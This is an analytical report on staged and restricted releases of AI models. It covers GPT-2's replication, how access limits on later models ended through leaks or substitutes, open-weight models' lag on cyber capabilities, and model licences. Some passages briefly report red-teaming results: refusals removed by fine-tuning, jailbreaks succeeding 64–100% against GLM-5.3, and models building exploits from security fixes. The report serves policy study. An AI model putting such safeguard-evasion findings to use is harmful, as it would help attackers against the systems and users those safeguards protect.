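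OpenAI's staff talked to Leahy almost immediately. They told him more about the possible misuses, but he still leaned towards publishing. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, thought that releasing this particular model would do little harm. But he then persuaded Leahy that researchers needed a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before somebody built a truly dangerous model, and Leahy kept his private. Leahy later told Shevlane that the prevailing norm had been "publish everything or we will make fun of you".

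The copy turned out to be worse than even the smallest GPT-2 OpenAI had released. In *Addendum*, Leahy admitted to "several rookie mistakes" in evaluating it, including mixing the training data with the test data. His decision to withhold the copy is good evidence that argument can persuade someone to hold a model back, although the model he withheld wasn't dangerous.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774M model. It scored slightly worse than the original 1.5B model on most measures of next-word prediction, but better than the 774M one. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, stresses that the two students had no experience in language modelling. They rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and adapted Grover's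 published code. They argued that plenty of others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect synthetic text.

The students put the cost of training the model at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They trained ten models, the first of which turned out to be the best, so the whole project used $500,000 worth of computing, all of it free from Google. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have trained one for under $10,000. None of these sums would have stopped a government or a well-funded propaganda group, though even the lowest might have deterred a casual spammer.

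Google had a commercial reason to give away computing power, since papers about GPT-2-like models advertised its specialised chips. According to Gokaslan, the Google team asked the students to release their model quietly because it didn't want headlines about handing out dangerous computing power. OpenAI could withhold its own files, but it had no influence over whether Google gave computing power to people building similar models.

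OpenAI's strict limits on access also encouraged copying. The Grover team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had asked for access to GPT-2. OpenAI offered a demonstration of one of the middle-sized models, without the weights or control over how the model chose its words. The team concluded that it couldn't do its research that way and built Grover instead. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but failed to get access. Giving researchers more access might have delayed public copies for longer, although each extra copy in a laboratory would have added to the risk of a leak.

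### Why other developers went along

Many developers that could have published large models chose not to. Hugging Face said in May that it would release nothing bigger than OpenAI had. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger of fake news, but it published only a 345M version of its text generator because it respected colleagues who had thought hard about the question. Nvidia published the code for its 8.3B model but not the weights. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity.

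These companies cooperated, but few seem to have believed GPT-2 was especially dangerous. One interviewee at Hugging Face thought it would be unfair to publish first after borrowing so much of OpenAI's work. Reasons like this can keep companies from publishing for a few months when they know each other and employ lawyers and press officers. They are less likely to stop a student looking for a good project, or anyone who stands to gain from being first.

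Grover's developers withheld the largest version from the public but gave it to researchers who asked by email, after vetting them with little more than a web search for their names. They released it fully in September, reasoning that other large models were already available. Salesforce had released CTRL that month with a request that people not use it to promote violence or hate. CTRL's developers said the request had no legal force.

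Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, estimating that a malicious person would have had to wait four to seven months to download something like the largest GPT-2. That wait had clearly ended by the time OpenGPT-2 came out, just over six months after the announcement. OpenAI published the original almost eleven weeks later, so for the last part of its schedule it was withholding a model that already had a close substitute.

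### What the absence of misuse can tell us

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. It added that it couldn't know about every threat.

There are at least three explanations for this. Staging may have worked by keeping the best model from wrongdoers until people were better prepared. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, since its text wandered off the subject and someone had to pick out the better samples. Or people may have misused it without OpenAI noticing. If OpenAI's monitoring had a one-in-ten chance of catching any given campaign, it would have had a 59% chance of missing all of five separate campaigns.

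These explanations are hard to separate because nobody released an equally capable model all at once in a similar year and tracked what happened. The closest comparison is the period after 22 August, when anyone could download OpenGPT-2. If staging had been preventing widespread misuse, some should have appeared then, but OpenAI still reported none in November. Eleven weeks is a short time and the monitoring was imperfect, so this is only modest evidence that the explanation is a weak model or unnoticed misuse rather than staging.

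GPT-2's legitimate uses are better documented than its misuses. *MIT Technology Review* reported in August that OpenAI had found people using the smaller models to complete code, help with grammar and develop question-answering systems for medicine. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) notes that the gaps between stages gave the company time to study such benefits as well as the risks.

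OpenAI's staged release of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, was a clearer success in 2021. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that they had worried about surveillance and had paid less attention to people using CLIP to steer image generators. People soon began doing so, and OpenAI took this into account in its later thinking.

### Publicity stunt or useful precedent?

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get into the newspapers. One researcher joked that the model had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8 points, "so it's dangerous now". Some journalists had also tried GPT-2 before other scientists could, which made the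 reaction worse.

AI research mostly advances in small steps, so a developer that wants to withhold a model has to explain why this step is dangerous when earlier ones were not. That explanation will also sound like a claim to a breakthrough, and university researchers already resented how much credit corporate laboratories received.

The complaint about reproducibility is stronger than the one about hype. Without the weights, data and training code, outsiders couldn't properly check OpenAI's results, including its claims about risk. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's results partly support his claim, since its detectors became more accurate and robust when it trained them on the output of larger models. But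 OpenAI could publish samples of that output without the weights, as it did in May.

People who worked on policy were much kinder. According to a retrospective from CSET, a Georgetown University centre for security and technology policy, they largely welcomed the attempt to develop publication norms, even if GPT-2 itself wasn't especially risky. The two groups were judging different things. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging had done little good here because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

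Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time of the release, later had doubts about acting on predictions. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes him comparing it to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20.

Outsiders could examine this decision better than most because OpenAI published its reasons, much of its evidence and the template for its sharing agreement. But it offered no way to appeal, and it responded unevenly to people who contacted it. Leahy had a call with OpenAI's staff within a day of threatening to publish, while the Brown students sent technical questions to GPT-2's developers and got no answer. Building a copy was the most effective way to object. A senior member of OpenAI admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to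 the final release.

OpenAI also chose who could study the larger models before the public got them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board", which could bring in a wider range of testers. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering report.

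## How long do limits on access hold?

OpenAI limited access to GPT-2 for almost nine months, but a close copy was available after six. Limits on later models have ended in three ways: the developer lifted them, the weights leaked, or someone else offered a substitute. A person who is shut out needs only one of these, so in practice a limit lasts until the first one happens.

A limit on access holds for much less time when there are several ways around it. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey treats these as independent routes whose rates add up. Suppose it would take an average of two years for an attacker to steal a model, one year for a rival to publish an equivalent, and one year for the attacker to find an intermediary who sells access. The rates are 0.5, 1 and 1 per year, which add up to 2.5, so the average wait until the first route succeeds is 1/2.5 years, or just under five months.

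| Model | What the developer limited | How the limit ended | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text) | Hosted access, from 11 June 2020 | OpenAI dropped its waiting list, 18 November 2021 | 525 days |
| DALL·E 2 (images) | Hosted access, from 6 April 2022 | Stability AI published a substitute, 22 August 2022 | 138 days |
| OPT-175B (text) | Weights, from 3 May 2022 | Other researchers published a substitute, July 2022 | About 10 weeks |
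| LLaMA (text) | Weights, from 24 February 2023 | The weights leaked, 3 March 2023 | 7 days |
| Kimi K3 (text and images) | Weights, from 16 July 2026 | Moonshot published them, 27 July 2026 | 11 days |

We can't estimate how long a typical limit lasts from the table, because these are famous cases and people remember leaks better than limits that held. For example, no copy of the weights of GPT-3 or DALL·E 2 has surfaced in public. Both models stayed on OpenAI's computers, and competition eventually weakened the limits.

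### GPT-3: the developer lifts the limit

In June 2020 OpenAI opened a private beta of its API for GPT-3, a model with over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and picked developers from a waiting list. It dropped the list 17 months later for developers in the countries it served. OpenAI credited its progress on safety, which included a content filter and versions of the model that followed instructions better. It still kept the weights, could see how developers used the model, and reviewed their applications before they launched them to the public.

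In March 2022, OpenAI reported that it had designed its rules and monitoring mainly around dangers it expected, such as misleading political content. It then caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including some it hadn't foreseen and others it hadn't expected to be so common. Examples included spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI changed its detection methods in response.

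This is much better evidence of learning than anything from GPT-2's staged release, when OpenAI found no actual cases of misuse and couldn't see what people did with their copies. It is still one-sided, because OpenAI could count the people it caught but not the influence campaigns it missed, and it never found out what the people on the waiting list would have done with access. OpenAI also learned most of this from the logs of its hosted service, which it could keep reading after it dropped the waiting list. The record therefore supports hosting a new model more strongly than it supports a waiting list.

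Developers had also gained an alternative to OpenAI's waiting list. In August 2021 AI21 Labs opened an API for Jurassic-1, a model with 178 billion parameters, to anyone who signed up. For the last three months of the waiting list, developers OpenAI had not approved could use a model about the same size as GPT-3. OpenAI may have ended the list because its safeguards were ready, because it had a rival, or both.

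Hosting GPT-3 behind an API protected its weights better than it protected information about them. OpenAI did not say which sizes of the model it offered, but Solaiman notes that outsiders worked them out with a testing tool from EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective.

### OPT-175B and LLaMA: copies escape

Meta tried to give researchers more than an API. In May 2022 it released OPT, a family of language models, and it built the largest, OPT-175B, to be comparable to GPT-3. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers at universities, companies, governments and civil-society groups had to apply for OPT-175B and could use it only for non-commercial research.

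No leak of OPT-175B became well known, and there was little reason to leak it because the model was far too large to run on a home computer. At two bytes per parameter, its files took up about 350 gigabytes. About ten weeks after Meta released OPT-175B, an international project of more than 1,000 researchers published BLOOM, a multilingual model of almost the same size, for anyone to download. The two models weren't equally good at every task, but someone who wanted to study the internals of a model that size no longer needed Meta's permission.

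Meta restricted access to LLaMA in nearly the same way in February 2023, with a very different result. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Meta approved researchers case by case. Seven days after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, in which downloaders share pieces of a file with each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Another person proposed adding the link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly to save Meta's bandwidth.

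LLaMA was a more tempting target because it was small. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, and the smallest version needed only about 14 gigabytes of memory before compression. Within a week of the leak, a programmer had released software that ran LLaMA on a MacBook. A few days later, researchers at Stanford announced that they had fine-tuned the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600.

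Limiting downloads to approved researchers protects a model less with each person approved, because a single leak lets everyone else copy the files. Suppose each researcher has a 1-in-500 chance of passing on the files. The chance of at least one leak is 8% with 40 researchers and 86% with 1,000. Careful vetting can lower each person's chance, but a developer that wants a broad research community to study its model has to accept a high chance of a leak.

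The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked seven days after its release, too soon for Meta to learn much from limiting access. Meta would have learned little about fraudsters even from a longer trial, because the approved users were researchers. After the leak, Meta defended its approach, kept approving researchers and sent takedown notices to websites. When it released Llama 2 in July 2023, 144 days after the first LLaMA, it let nearly anyone who accepted its terms download the weights.

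Copies can also spread openly. On Hugging Face, a gate restricts downloads from a model's page but doesn't lock the files themselves. Someone who has passed the gate can upload the files to a new page under their own account and leave it ungated. Other people can then download the model without giving the developer their names. Many such copies have been converted to a different format or compressed to run on smaller machines, so users may prefer them for reasons unrelated to the gate.

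Only some ungated re-uploads break the developer's terms. Meta's terms for the first LLaMA did not allow people to pass on the weights, but the Llama 2 licence did, provided they included a copy of the terms. Meta's form for Llama 2 therefore did little to restrict access, and it gave Meta only a partial record of users, since people who got the weights elsewhere never filled it in.

### DALL·E 2: somebody else publishes a substitute

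OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022 and admitted users slowly from a waiting list. It filtered requests for sexual and violent images and restricted realistic pictures of real people. In May it reported that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, or fewer than 15 in every 100,000 images downloaded or shared. In July OpenAI began inviting a million more people.

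The low rate was reassuring about a monitored service whose selected users knew they could lose their accounts, but it could not show what people would make with a similar model and no supervision. On 22 August, Stability AI published the weights of such a model, Stable Diffusion. It ran on a good gaming computer, and users could switch off its safety filter. Stable Diffusion had first gone through a brief hosted stage, which ended early when its weights leaked.

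OpenAI ended its waiting list 37 days later, on 28 September. It said it had made its filters more robust and built new ways to detect misuse. That may well be true, but by then a waiting list no longer kept image generation from anyone with a suitable computer. People who wanted images that OpenAI forbade had the strongest reason to switch to Stable Diffusion. Until the list ended, law-abiding people who preferred an easy website had to wait. OpenAI's rules still restricted what people did with DALL·E 2, but did much less to limit the number of harmful images overall.

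The delay had still lasted 138 days, but there was no flaw for defenders to patch in that time.

### How far behind are open models now?

For the most capable hosted models, the substitute most likely to fall outside all the developer's controls is an open-weight model. Two recent estimates of how long one takes to arrive look contradictory. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the lag at six to seven months, while Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put it at about three.

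Both estimates measure how long ago closed models first reached the score of the best open model. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, used an index that combines cybersecurity tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April).

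Raschka compared models on an index of general ability. On 3 December the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

Part of the difference comes from the dates of the two estimates. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after Epoch AI's estimate, and was then 64 days behind. No better open model appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days by the time Raschka wrote. Epoch AI's estimate also includes time after the open model's release. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, when GPT-5.5 was four to five months old. Measured at release, the lag is therefore about two months for Kimi K3.1 Pro and four to five months for GLM-5.3.

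Most of what remains seems to come from the skills the indexes measure. Some open models have scores for both general ability and hacking, and each of them was further behind at hacking:

| Open model | General ability | Short cyber tasks | Simulated network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.2 months | 5 months | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 4 months | Almost 7 months |
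| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months | No figure | About 5 months |

*How far behind is open-source AI?* gives the general figures for DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. Raschka gives the general figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, using a related index. The cyber figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published those in the first two rows in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and tested Kimi K3.1 Pro later.

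AISI's short tasks cover separate skills, such as finding a flaw in a website. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. It also ran simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps on a company network of about 20 machines, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. In ten runs of this attack, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there were few simulations and they had no defenders.

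The lag is also longer for at least one skill besides hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its studies, reports that open models are about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. For general ability, Epoch estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

The measured lag also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can, deliberately or not, train a model on public questions or on others like them. If so, some open models look closer to the frontier than they are. AISI's method is slightly biased in the other direction, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance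 out of the open models.

### What an average lag hides

The time open models take to catch up with closed ones varies widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open models, of which only 23 improved on every earlier open model. Those 23 lagged closed models by 2.2 to 9.8 months. A developer that planned around the average lag could lose its lead in little more than two months, or keep it longer than expected.

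The lag also differs between users. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A hospital or government agency that won't run a Chinese model must therefore wait longer for a substitute than a criminal who will. This is the risk described in Commey's model, that restriction delays excluded defenders more than attackers.

Hardware has a similar effect. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a small organisation may have to rent access from a hosting company. Using an open model can also be very cheap. AISI calculated that one long attack simulation cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra attempts help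 if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step each time.

Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A thief inside a laboratory could therefore obtain the capability well before any public model has it.

An attacker may also not need the best model. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 per release. For this purpose, GLM-5.3 is already an adequate substitute for a frontier model, however far it trails the frontier on an index.

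The question of adequacy explains a disagreement about whether restrictions on models such as Claude Mythos Preview were already pointless. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had closed the gap. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release and was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

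Uren's argument was stronger by September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had "now arrived", about five months after Anthropic announced it. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits from the impression that its own restricted release bought valuable time. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, close behind Mythos Preview's 165. Epoch AI cautions that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

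The danger can also grow while the lag stays the same. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held" since July, while openly available models had become better at hacking. Defenders had about as many months' warning as before, but the attacks they had to prepare for were more serious.

The gap in ability between open and closed models can widen even if the time lag stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so they could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. If it doubled every three months instead, with the same lag, closed models could complete tasks 2.8 times as long.

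US policy does little to delay these substitutes. The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The government restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but it relaxed some rules in January 2026. Commey notes that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a company from publishing weights it has already trained. Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available if the US banned American open weights. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would do little to stop people willing to break the law.

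### Holding back only the weights

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can test the model first, or host it for a while before letting people download it. Many release the weights on the day they announce the model, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, DeepSeek with R1 and OpenAI with gpt-oss.

OpenAI did its staging of gpt-oss in private. It had planned to release the model in mid-July 2025 but postponed it for more safety tests, and published two sizes on 5 August. During the tests, OpenAI's researchers imitated a skilled attacker by fine-tuning the larger version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For example, they trained it on hacking exercises and, for biology, let it browse the web. Testing only the unaltered model would not have shown what it could do once users had removed its refusals.

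Even the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI also found that the altered model was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. These results supported the argument that releasing the weights would add little risk. Outside experts reviewed the method, and once the weights were public, other laboratories could try the same experiment.

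Such a test can reveal a dangerous capability while the developer can still withhold the model. But it involves no users, so it can't show what millions of them will think of doing, and it may miss what a better fine-tuning method would bring out a year later. Many people were able to experiment with gpt-oss, since the larger model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's comparison with other open models was also made as of August 2025, but the release is permanent.

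Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights, so outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still withhold them. A week after the launch, British and American government testers published their first results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, they gave the model a known software flaw and measured whether it could build a complete attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models.

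The eleven days therefore gave testers enough time to establish that the hosted model was well behind the best closed models at hacking, but not enough to do everything they wanted. AISI had said it would run its standard comparison with other open models only after Moonshot released the weights. A hosted test also can't show what the model could do after an attacker fine-tuned it, so the score is better evidence of what Kimi K3 could do at the time than of its maximum capability.

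Moonshot also learned little from the hosted stage about misuse by a growing public. Demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it stopped accepting new subscribers after three days (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot had announced the date for publishing the weights in advance and gave no sign of what test result would have changed it. It also had a commercial reason to keep to that date, since publication would let other companies run Kimi K3 on their own computers. The low hacking score made publication look safer, but we don't know whether a high one would have stopped it.

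In August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would therefore delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks could be enough to find an obvious weakness in the model's refusals, but not to make those refusals permanent.

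GLM-5.3's refusals were weak even without any training to remove them. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The result comes from a competitor, but others can check it because the weights are public. CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on 17 September, almost three weeks after Z.ai's planned release date for the weights.

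## What do model licences restrict, and can developers enforce them?

A licence is the only control a developer has over weights that people have downloaded. Licence terms range from a ban on all commercial use to little more than a requirement to keep a copyright notice. Some terms are meant to prevent harm and many protect the developer's business, but it is uncertain how many of them courts would enforce.

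### The main kinds of licence

Research-only licences are among the strictest. Meta used them for OPT-175B and the first LLaMA, and some developers still restrict commercial use. According to IntuitionLabs, Mistral's Non-Production License bars companies from supplying a model commercially without separate permission from Mistral. Mistral releases other models, including its Mistral 3 family, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

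Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) forbid particular uses of a model. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that developers without lawyers often had to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and not releasing it. OpenRAIL, the best-known variety, lets anyone use, modify and share a model as long as they pass on its list of forbidden uses.

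The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual model, forbids, among other things, breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. A company that fine-tunes BLOOM and publishes the result must include those restrictions in its own terms, and so must anyone who builds on that company's version. Stable Diffusion's licence works the same way. It forbids, for example, using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation".

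Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 2 in July 2023. Most companies could use the model commercially, on several conditions:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needed a separate licence from Meta.
- Users had to follow an acceptable use policy, which banned harassment, violence and practising medicine or law without a licence.
- Nobody could use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve a different large language model.

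Meta dropped the last condition a year later with Llama 3.1. Instead, developers who built a new model from Llama had to begin its name with "Llama". Meta's terms for Llama 3.2, from September 2024, also did not allow people living in the European Union or companies based there to use the models that handle images. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with those models. Meta had blamed the restriction on the unpredictability of European regulation.

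Google's early Gemma models had a separate policy on prohibited uses, although Google claimed no rights in their output. Google seems to have changed these terms with Gemma 4, because SoftwareSeni's *Open weights vs open source and the Apache 2.0 licensing shift* lists only the earlier versions alongside Llama and Mistral's research models.

Permissive licences began with ordinary software. The MIT licence gives people permission "to deal in the Software without restriction", provided that they keep the notice. OpenAI used Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, and Alibaba uses it for most of its Qwen models. NVIDIA (2026) wrote its own agreement, dated 2 April, which allows commercial use and derivative models, and under which NVIDIA claims no ownership of outputs.

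Some licences look permissive but have an extra condition. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added paragraph, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It requires any company with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in its product. The software licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB nonetheless classifies these terms as permissive in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. Moonshot changed the terms a year later for Kimi K3, so a company can't assume that the licence it checked for one version applies to the next.

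### Safety, business and the law

A clause's wording doesn't always reveal its purpose. The table sorts the common clauses by what they mainly seem meant to achieve.

| Clause | Examples | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No harassment, disinformation or other named harms | BLOOM, Stable Diffusion, Llama | Preventing harm |
| Research or non-commercial use only | First LLaMA, some Mistral models | Business, sometimes also preventing harm |
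| Free only for smaller companies | Llama, Liquid AI's models | Business |
| Credit to the original developer | Llama, Kimi K2 | Business |
| No training of other models on outputs | Llama 2, Tencent's Hunyuan | Business |
| No rights in certain places | Llama 3.2 with images, Hunyuan | Avoiding legal duties |
| Keep the tool that marks content as AI-made | Licences covered by California's AI Transparency Act | Meeting a legal duty |

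Liquid AI is unusually open about the commercial purpose of its *LFM License*. The licence copies most of Apache 2.0 but ends a company's commercial rights once its annual revenue exceeds $10 million. Liquid AI says it wants to encourage free use for research and projects while still being able to charge large businesses. It deliberately set no limit on the number of users, so a popular free project can keep using the model.

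Research-only terms are harder to classify. Meta's terms for the first LLaMA allowed academics to test the model but kept it away from companies that might compete with Meta and businesses that might deploy it carelessly. A licence that forbids only commercial use does little to stop a harasser who isn't trying to make money, so a developer worried mainly about harassment would have chosen a different clause.

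A permissive licence can also have commercial effects. Microsoft had exclusive cloud rights to OpenAI's API, but GeekWire reported that gpt-oss fell outside that arrangement because of its Apache licence, so any cloud company, including Amazon, could offer it.

Even a clause about harm can reflect the developer's other interests. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which banned military uses. Within days, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, so its objection to military use depended largely on which country's military was involved.

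### How widely developers use these clauses

McDuff and colleagues collected 77 clauses restricting use from seven licences to study how they differ. Two of the researchers independently labelled the uses that each clause restricted, then compared the labels with existing lists of AI harms, which produced 22 types of restriction. Almost all the licences had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but they varied much more on medicine and military use. A few clauses were specific to one kind of product, such as a ban on malware in a licence for code models.

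The share of licensed models on Hugging Face with a RAIL licence rose from 1% in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24% (41,700 models) in January 2024. Many of these models were variants of Stable Diffusion, whose licence requires people to pass on its restrictions, so their developers did not necessarily choose RAIL out of concern about misuse. By number of downloads, RAIL came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

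McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences. One said that licensing was "not our expertise", and another had avoided changing an existing licence because users would struggle to tell the versions apart. The researchers recommended a standard core of clauses with optional additions, which a developer could select through an online form.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive licences and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. McDuff and colleagues had counted every licensed model, including thousands that hardly anyone downloads, so these figures don't necessarily mean that restrictions had become less common since 2024.

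Developers sometimes publish a use policy alongside a licence that contradicts it. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the Qwen model pages and licences don't mention it. For Qwen models released under Apache 2.0, the licence gives people broad rights to use and modify the model, and its conditions for sharing the model don't include following Alibaba's policy. Somebody who downloads Qwen may never see the policy, and can point to the licence if Alibaba complains.

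### The European exemption

EU law gives some developers a reason to avoid restrictive licences. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53(2) lifts these duties for a model released under a "free and open-source" licence, which lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The weights and information about the model's design and use must also be public. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

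A research-only licence doesn't fit this description, and neither does one that denies Europeans any rights. It is less clear whether a developer would also lose the exemption by including a few narrow bans, such as one on harassment. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, doesn't accept licences that exclude particular fields of use, but the Act is worded differently. Because of this uncertainty, a cautious developer may drop the safety terms.

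For the most capable models, though, the choice of licence doesn't affect these duties. As Chae and colleagues note, the exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such risk. The incentive to choose a permissive licence therefore applies mainly to developers of smaller models, including image and video generators that people can run at home.

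### Does anyone own the weights?

Licences for ordinary software rely on copyright. Copying someone's program without permission is normally illegal, and the licence gives permission on conditions. A person who breaks those conditions loses permission, so the owner can sue for infringement even if the person never signed anything. An American appeals court confirmed in 2008, in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, that open-source conditions can work this way.

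This mechanism fails if copyright doesn't cover the weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright law probably doesn't protect them, for two reasons. Copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in a model. Choosing the data and the training method is much like giving instructions, and the US Copyright Office doesn't treat someone who only gives a machine instructions as the author of what it makes. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

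Like model weights, a compiled computer program is a long list of numbers that nobody can read, yet copying one is infringement. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because a compiler translates code that a human wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any form. This distinction is plausible, but a court could decide that designing a training run involves enough human creativity for copyright to apply. Chae and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was still no settled precedent.

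A developer could try to claim something other than the weights themselves:

- **The training data.** A collection of data can have its own copyright if someone selected it creatively. Most developers scrape the data automatically, however, and own little of it. To argue that the weights contain the data would also help the authors and newspapers who are suing them for copying.
- **The software that runs the model.** Copyright probably does protect this, but other programs can usually run the same weights, so users can do without it.

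The United States has no separate legal right in databases. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about whether Canadian and EU law protect model weights, but a licence might still be stronger in one country than in another.

### Who has agreed to the terms?

Without copyright, a developer has to rely on a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. In the hypothetical case of Heron, whose licence forbids fraud, Asha has to accept the licence to download the model from the official page. She then uploads a copy elsewhere without the terms, and Ben downloads it and uses it to run scams.

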